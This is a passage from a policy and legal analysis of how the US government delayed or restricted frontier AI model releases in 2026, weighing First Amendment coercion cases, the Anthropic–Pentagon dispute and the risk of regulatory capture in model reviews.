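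| European AI Act and code | Statute, orders before launch disputed | Published | Yes, before a fine | All covered models | Unclear for emergency orders | Yes, before a fine | EU court |

The encryption rules were long and public, but the Ninth Circuit found no clear standard in them in Daniel Bernstein's case, in an opinion it later withdrew. In Europe, it is unclear whether a company can break the AI Act before it puts a model on the market.

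The order against Anthropic's models is disputed on three of the seven tests. Its legal authority depends largely on whether a foreigner who uses a model remotely has received an export. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the order is "the mandatory preclearance regime" that President Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. This objection is stronger as a criticism of the policy than as a legal argument, because that disclaimer limits only the voluntary review in the same section of the executive order, and Fable 5 was already on sale.

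Anthropic says that the government had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. Anthropic's chief executive had argued the point with officials, so the company had some chance to reply. But the letter that followed cited foreign military intelligence instead, and Anthropic says that Chinese access had never come up. If a company answers one concern and is then restricted for another, it has not really had a hearing.

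The dispute over equal treatment arises because other models could find the same software flaws. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to share the weakness. A defender of the order could point out that officials restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, but OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. OpenAI's willingness to cooperate might explain the difference, as might Anthropic's existing legal fight with the Pentagon, but outsiders could not check without a published standard.

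It is harder to tell whether OpenAI consented to the GPT-5.6 preview. White House officials called the arrangement voluntary, while The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) treated the launch as the first that a federal review had cleared. American courts have a body of law on when an official's request becomes coercion.

### What the courts have decided about informal pressure

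Most of this law concerns speech. The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing protected speech, and officials have sometimes tried to get around that bar by pressuring businesses that carry other people's speech.

The Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could recommend prosecutions but could not punish anyone. The commission sent a book wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices listing "objectionable" publications, including the novel *Peyton Place*. The notices asked for cooperation and usually mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. Local police also received the lists, and an officer usually visited Silverstein to ask what he had done about them, so he returned the books to their publishers.

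The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. Silverstein could have legally ignored the notices, but his compliance was not voluntary, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The commission had also used a vague standard and provided no hearing or judicial review. These faults match several of the seven tests. Officials could still consult a distributor privately if they genuinely wanted to help him obey a valid law.

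Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that anyone who disagreed with the commission could go to court or wait to be prosecuted. The majority saw that a wholesaler would do neither, because losing a few titles cost him too little to be worth a lawsuit. This was one reason it let four publishers sue, even though the commission had never written to them.

The next case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), involved a much more powerful official, Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that regulates insurers. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA. The Court ruled unanimously that, if the NRA's claims were true, Vullo had violated the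 First Amendment.

The justices asked whether a reasonable person, knowing the context, would understand the official to be threatening government action to punish or suppress speech. They accepted four factors as useful guides, according to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw: the official's words and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. None is decisive alone. An official who offers to overlook a violation can be as coercive as one who threatens to prosecute it.

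Justice Jackson added that coercion by itself does not violate the First Amendment. Governments coerce people lawfully whenever they enforce a statute, so a court must also ask how the coercion harmed someone's speech.

The NRA established the principle but did not get damages from Vullo. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes the court's reason, a "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against insurers and harming the NRA's speech. In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, as SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records.

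A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court made such suits harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Six justices held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform restricted that plaintiff's posts. That was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure began. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that the same harm was likely to happen again soon.

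The ruling did not settle when a government request becomes coercion. Dorf on Law's *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) suggests that the majority's reasoning still bears on this question. It is hard to say that officials forced a platform to remove a post it would have removed anyway. The three dissenters saw the record very differently. Alito (2024), in *Murthy v. Missouri*, opened with the trial judge's description of "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign".

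Plaintiffs can sometimes meet the *Murthy* standard. In April 2026 a federal judge in Illinois found that two cabinet members had probably violated the First Amendment by getting Facebook to remove a group and Apple to remove an app, both of which tracked immigration officers. According to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), both companies had previously reviewed and accepted the material but removed it right after officials contacted them, and the officials then took credit in public. The judge also found that the officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals. The judge could order the officials to stop, but could not make the companies restore anything. The ruling is still preliminary (Calvert, *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, 2026).

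### Was the request to limit GPT-5.6 coercive?

The request would be easy to judge in two extreme cases. It would be persuasion if a White House adviser with no power over exports asked a company to wait two weeks and accepted a refusal, and a threat if the Commerce Secretary said that launching on Thursday would bring an export order on Friday.

The real events fall between the two. The offices that approached OpenAI asked for a limited release, and nobody has reported that they mentioned penalties. Neither office issues export licences, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has that power, and he had used it against Anthropic 12 days before he warned OpenAI not to proceed without approval from more agencies. OpenAI's public statement suggests that it expected trouble if it refused. A judge could reasonably decide either way under the four guides from *Vullo*. Regulatory power points strongly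 towards coercion, the wording of the original request points away from it, and the evidence on the other two is mixed.

Even if the request was coercive, a court would have to find that it suppressed speech. Judges have protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it is unclear how far that reasoning extends to a model's weights or to a service that answers questions. The purpose of the request also matters. In 2025, when politicians objected to how chatbots described Trump, two First Amendment experts told Platformer that *Vullo* gave the companies a strong legal position (*The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, 2025). The officials who approached OpenAI were instead worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer systems, and a court might treat their request as ordinary product regulation. OpenAI could also argue that the officials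 had exceeded their legal powers, but the officials could reply that they had only made a request.

OpenAI would have the best claim to sue, since it lost sales and knew what officials had said. But it also had strong reasons not to, because it needed the same officials for its next model and, according to the Miami Herald, had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 8 June. Like Silverstein, a developer may find it cheaper to comply than to fight, even though it has far more money at stake than Silverstein did.

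An excluded customer would have more reason to sue but less evidence. If OpenAI put a security company on its list and officials removed it, the company could identify a decision, an official and a loss, which is the kind of proof *Murthy* requires. A company that OpenAI never proposed could not, because OpenAI might have started with a small group anyway. Both would have a harder case once the preview ended after 13 days, because a judge can't usefully forbid a restriction that has already ended unless the customer shows that another is likely soon.

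Ordinary users are in the weakest position to challenge a delay. The *Murthy* plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear what other people wanted to post, and the Court rejected this because they lacked a specific connection to any speaker. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had a closer connection to Fable 5. Its complaint, as quoted by MLex, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model. A contract makes the loss more concrete, but Legion dropped its suit before any judge considered this argument.

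### The case for acting informally

Supporters of informal delay argue that a release could cause irreversible harm. Statutes take years to pass and new models arrive every few months, so waiting for Congress would leave some releases unchecked. Some of the evidence is secret, which rules out an open debate about each model. Someone still has to decide, and supporters argue that an elected government has a better claim to do so than a company that profits from the launch.

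The danger is real, but it varies greatly between releases. A company can reduce it by switching off a hosted model, as Anthropic did within hours, but that would not undo a cyberattack that had already shut down a hospital or stolen military secrets. The argument for delay is strongest for open models, which the government's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out.

Congress has indeed been slow, and by December 2026 it still had not passed a law on the release of frontier models. But officials can publish a standard, set themselves a deadline and give written reasons without Congress, and the Commerce Department regularly writes rules. The need for speed also becomes a weaker excuse for improvised requests as officials make more of them. Supporters of informal action could answer that a published threshold would soon be out of date, or would show developers how to stay just below it.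 Those are reasons to revise a standard often and perhaps to keep the test questions secret, but they do not explain why a company should not be told how long a delay may last.

Loveless sets out the principle of acting first and settling the technical dispute later, which is fair in a true emergency as long as someone does settle the dispute. In June, the government lifted its order after private talks, and no independent body ever decided whether the jailbreak had justified the order.

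Secrecy is a stronger argument. If officials know that a model can break into a particular weapons system, explaining this publicly would help an enemy. But a company's lawyers can't answer evidence they aren't allowed to see, and officials may be tempted to hide a weak case by classifying it. One compromise is to follow the bird flu review, in which the American board heard classified evidence and still published its reasoning. Officials could do something similar with a few cleared engineers from the company and an independent panel. Besides, much of the evidence against Fable 5 came from Amazon's researchers and was not a state secret.

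Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But Congress is also elected, and it had not given anyone a general power to approve AI models. The President's allies also disagreed about what voters had chosen. David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned after the GPT-5.6 request that restricting access to the best models departed from Trump's strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A supporter could answer that presidents often have to settle such disputes before the next election. But voters can hold a president responsible only for decisions they know about, so the argument that presidents answer to voters is hard to reconcile with an unpublished framework.

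These points make a good case for officials to ask for a short delay when they have found a specific danger. They do not justify an open-ended delay or secret approval of individual customers, because neither urgency nor classified evidence requires those measures.

### The case for requiring a statute

Others think that only legislation can make such delays legitimate. Bullock praised the draft Great American AI Act as a serious attempt to handle the risks in a "legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has complained that the United States regulates AI without clear, transparent rules, which leaves companies to negotiate case by case.

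They argue first that a power to withhold a product from hundreds of millions of people is too large for officials to take for themselves, so it must come from the legislature. Companies that are free to refuse can agree to a delay without any law, just as they agree to testing. But their agreement is a much less convincing justification after officials have shown what may happen to a company that refuses. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls the reviews under Trump's order "nominally voluntary", partly because of the threat of an export order.

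Supporters of a statute also say that only a law can bind officials to meet deadlines, give reasons and allow appeals. The executive branch could adopt such rules itself, which would be a real improvement, but a president can revoke an executive order at any time. A developer with a statutory right to a hearing would not have to rely on the goodwill of the officials it was arguing with.

Whether a statute makes delays more legitimate depends on what Congress puts in it. Lutnick's order relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which also closed off most challenges in court. The FRONTIER Act would do better on most of the seven tests, though courts would usually not review its provisional orders. If Congress granted a vague power with no appeal, a company would be worse off than it is now, because it could no longer argue that officials lacked authority.

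Another objection to requiring a statute is that, until Congress passes one, officials who discovered a grave danger would have to let the release go ahead. Some supporters of the requirement may accept that risk to keep government limited, but most people probably would not if the model could help kill thousands. A better rule would let officials request a delay in the meantime, provided they put the request in writing, set an end date, tell Congress and promise not to punish a refusal with an unrelated power. If the danger is so great that they cannot accept a refusal, they should use a power they clearly have and defend it before a judge.

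The case for requiring a statute is strongest when the company has no real choice about the delay. If a developer can refuse without fear, a delay needs little more to be legitimate than honesty about who asked for it and why.

### Customers, foreigners and allies

Most of this debate concerns what the government owes the developer. Other people also lost something in 2026, usually without any chance to object.

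Customers had built their work around models that became unavailable overnight. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found that customers and developers worried about how readily the government would intervene again. Customers could not have answered the technical evidence, and consulting each of them before an emergency order would be impractical. But officials could still have given them an explanation, a way to request an exemption, and a notice period when the danger allowed one. The Rhode Island commission tried to keep certain books from teenagers and ended up keeping them from adults too. Similarly, the June order targeted foreigners but also cut off Americans, so officials should have had to consider whether a narrower restriction would work.

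Foreign users had even less influence. They can't vote in American elections, and a statute would not change that. Governments commonly refuse to send sensitive technology abroad, and nobody has a general right to buy another country's products. But the order treated allies and adversaries alike, and when officials first relaxed it for Mythos 5, they did so only for American institutions. A government that encourages the world to depend on its companies' models should at least tell those customers why it is cutting them off.

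The delays affected allied governments as customers and as reviewers. When the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI, Britain lost early information about risks to its own citizens. British ministers had no formal way to contest the request, so they had to lobby. A standing agreement could give close allies notice of a delay and access to the test results, even if Washington kept the final decision.

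The people a dangerous release might harm are also absent from the negotiations. If hackers shut down a hospital, its patients would not have been on any list of trusted partners, and many of them would live outside the United States. Their interests support some power to delay releases, but also weigh against a delay that keeps a defensive tool from the hospital's security team while attackers use another model to find the same flaws.

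## How the channels can be captured

Officials and developers mostly negotiate over a model's release in private, and both have interests besides safety. A developer wants to start selling, and an administration may want to reward its friends or punish its critics. Regulatory capture occurs when officials use a public power to serve such private or partisan interests instead of the public.

### What counts as capture

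The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

Almost every rule helps some company, so capture is easy to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard, under which an industry captures regulation by deliberately and repeatedly turning it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour and that the industry worked to bring this about.

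A regulator can agree with a company without being captured by it. Anthropic reported that CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. That judgment would suggest capture if CAISI's own tests had shown the safeguards to be weak, or if Anthropic had interfered with the tests. Without evidence of either, the simplest explanation is that the safeguards were strong.

Capture can happen without bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Officials who know less than an industry have to ask it for help, and the experts they find often work for companies with a stake in the answer. Frontier AI changes quickly, its developers know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), these conditions make capture more likely.

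Most of this research concerns companies, but Carpenter and Moss's standard also works for governments if one replaces the industry's interest with the administration's.

### What testers get from the companies they test

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The study recorded what the experts suspected and did not measure how often companies actually changed a policy.

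Control of information has since become a more practical problem. After the export order, Anthropic promised computing power and staff for the government's tests. It also offered evaluations and tools that officials could apply "across the field". This offer may matter most, because a company that supplies the tests can influence what counts as dangerous in its competitors' models as well as its own.

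The government has few resources of its own. ABC News reports that CAISSI (formerly CAISI) receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that staff cuts have eliminated decades of government expertise on cybersecurity threats. It adds that the June executive order doesn't specify how the agencies will find people to test advanced models.

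Outside help can also bring conflicts of interest. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. Nothing suggests that Meta influenced the benchmark, but agencies that use it to test Meta's or its competitors' models should know about Meta's stake.

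### Private comments on the rules

Companies also help shape the rules. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the executive order. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and their trade groups to discuss security concerns about advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later commented on a draft of the thirty-day review framework that the public has never seen.

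The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

This secrecy makes it impossible to tell how the companies' comments changed the framework. The leaked details don't fit a simple case of capture. The framework reportedly covers closed models, which are these companies' main products, and leaves out the open models that compete with them. Companies writing rules for their own benefit would more likely have covered the open models and left out their own.

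The cut in the maximum review period from 90 days to 30 looks more like capture, because it followed the reported campaign by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both control AI developers. But a critic would still have to show that the public needed the longer period, which is not obvious, since SecureBio completed its report on GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days.

### Limits on the government's own testers

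On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of these officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. The administration was increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Officials were also struggling over who would review models. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials thought it gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

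Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In his letter, he supported the NSA's role in dealing with security threats, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

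The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the administration changed its plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). ABC News reports that the centre hired a director that month and fired them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Critics of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money.

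CAISSI has not stopped publishing entirely. On 24 November it invited public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But the guide covers methods, whereas the pause applied to findings about particular models.

CAISI could have kept attack methods secret, which is a reasonable aim, and still published its conclusions. The pause in publishing suits both sides of the negotiations. Officials don't have to explain why they restricted one model and cleared another, and companies don't have to answer publicly for bad results. CAISI cannot delay a release, so the pause also took away one of its few ways to put pressure on a company. Nobody has shown, however, that officials altered a finding.

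### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented accusation that the administration used a security power for political ends concerns a ban on a supplier rather than a model's release. Anthropic provided Claude to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

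On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

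Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic's terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, and that the company wanted to approve operational decisions. Michael later said that, according to Anthropic's leaders, the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon more broadly, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

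Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also found this hostility hard to reconcile with an email that Michael sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

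In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent it from doing necessary work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority considered what Anthropic might do and disregarded its motive. Under that reasoning, an openly negotiated contract term could make a supplier a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, raised the same concern. She thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate and deceptive subversion.

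The two rulings differ partly because they applied different laws. The law Lin applied concerns sabotage by "an adversary", a word missing from the other law's definition. But the appeals court also found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, which is harder to reconcile with Lin's ruling. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work.

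The evidence of a political motive is unusually strong because officials expressed their anger in public. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". They also had a serious concern about a supplier's control over how the military uses its product, which persuaded two appeals judges. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that concern by buying from another company, as Lin said it was free to do. It didn't need to stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

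It is unclear whether this dispute influenced the export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. But the NSA was using Mythos when the Commerce Department issued the order, and two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model. These facts make revenge less likely as the main motive, but the government has not published the evidence that could settle the question.

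### Export licences in return for money

The government can also gain financially from its power over exports. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. That August, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, with 25 per cent going to the government.

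A 15 per cent payment from Nvidia to the government would not make exports of its H20 chip any safer. A supporter could argue that the H20 was a weakened chip, so the security risk was small and taxpayers might as well benefit, but if the export was safe, the government had little reason to require a licence. The arrangement also raised legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors in late August 2025 that the government had not yet issued a regulation requiring the payment.

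A government that earns money from licences has a reason to grant them, and a reason to keep requiring them after the danger has passed. A similar conflict could arise if the US government took the stake in OpenAI that the company was discussing in July 2026. Federal officials would then review models from both a company the government partly owned and its competitors.

### Partners and rivals

When Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the Fable 5 bypass, Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold access to Claude through its cloud service, but it also developed competing models. A shutdown might have helped Amazon as a competitor while hurting it as an investor and distributor, so its motive is hard to infer from its interests. What Jassy wanted officials to do is not public. A company that finds a safety fault in a partner's product should be able to report it. The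 more serious problem is that officials acted a day later and have never published their own evaluation of the fault.

A rival can gain from a restriction without having sought it. OpenAI clearly benefited from the ban on Anthropic, announcing a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours, but that does not show that it asked for the ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, though in a personal capacity.

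Early access to a model can also give companies an advantage. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The White House opposed a plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026). A software company with early access could fix its products before its competitors did and advertise this. Companies with such access have reason to keep the list of recipients short and to avoid criticising whoever controls it.

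No public evidence shows that a partner lobbied to keep a competitor out. But the government has published no standard for choosing partners, so an excluded company could not tell whether lobbying or an ordinary security decision had kept it out.

Partners may also influence future restrictions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping Anthropic draft its scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. If officials adopted the scale, these companies would have helped decide which faults justify action against a competitor.

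### Whether Amodei's plan is regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks championed deregulation as the White House's AI adviser until he left in March, according to Tech Brew's *Trump’s AI reversal*.

Stigler's theory gives some reason for suspicion. Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a smaller competitor can. A government rule allowing releases only with adequate safeguards would also favour companies that keep their weights private, as Anthropic does, because people can remove safeguards from a downloaded model.

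On the other hand, the plan's speed limit would hurt Anthropic, which is among the leaders, by giving competitors time to catch up. Anthropic's earlier framework would also spare most start-ups, because it covers only companies with very large AI revenues or research budgets.

Sacks has identified a conflict of interest, but not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. No legislature has adopted the plan, so it has not yet turned any regulation away from the public interest. The conflict is a good reason to examine the plan's details, especially the size thresholds, the treatment of open models and the choice of evaluators.

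Companies can also capture policy by keeping regulation weak, which was a main concern of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Sacks himself reportedly joined the campaign against the May draft of Trump's executive order. That campaign fits the definition of capture at least as well as Amodei's proposal does, since policy did change afterward.

### Remedies

Publishing test results would make it harder for companies and officials to misuse a review. If CAISI had released comparable summaries for Fable 5 and competing models, outsiders could have judged whether the government was treating Anthropic unfairly. Companies would also find it harder to ignore bad results. But the law would have to require publication by a deadline, because officials can end a voluntary practice with a single instruction, as they did in June.

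Officials should also publish companies' comments on draft rules, though this would not give everyone equal influence. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules and found that agencies changed rules to suit businesses but not other commenters.

Two further remedies would change who pays auditors and who chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to companies selecting their own outside assessors, as they currently do. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit.

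An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013), the researchers assigned auditors at random to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to know how much each one helped.

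AI audits would be harder to reform in this way. Pollution auditors can use standard instruments, but there is no accepted way to measure some of the dangers of frontier models. Few organisations are qualified to try, so a random draw might have only a handful of candidates. Central funding would not guarantee auditors access to the models. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but still depends on developers for access. The fee scheme proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would also be optional, so a company that disliked its auditor might leave. A law could make both payment and access compulsory.

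Such a law would make the clearinghouse a target for capture. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and increased partisan influence on them. Random assignment would help here too, because it would keep officials from choosing a hostile auditor for a company they dislike.

Recusal, in which people withdraw from decisions that affect their own interests, does more harm in a field with so few experts. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee and advises CAISI, will stay out of all of CAISI's model evaluations. This prevents him from favouring OpenAI but deprives a small centre of an excellent judge of technical evidence. Recusal makes most sense for people who decide whether to restrict a model. Experts who only give advice could instead disclose their interests, and officials could get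 a second opinion.

Amazon supplied evidence in its June report but did not make the decision, so recusal would not have solved the problem with the report. Officials should ask a tester with no stake in the outcome to try to reproduce such a finding before they act, or within days of acting if the danger is too urgent to wait. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. An independent tester could have checked this early in the eighteen days the export controls lasted.
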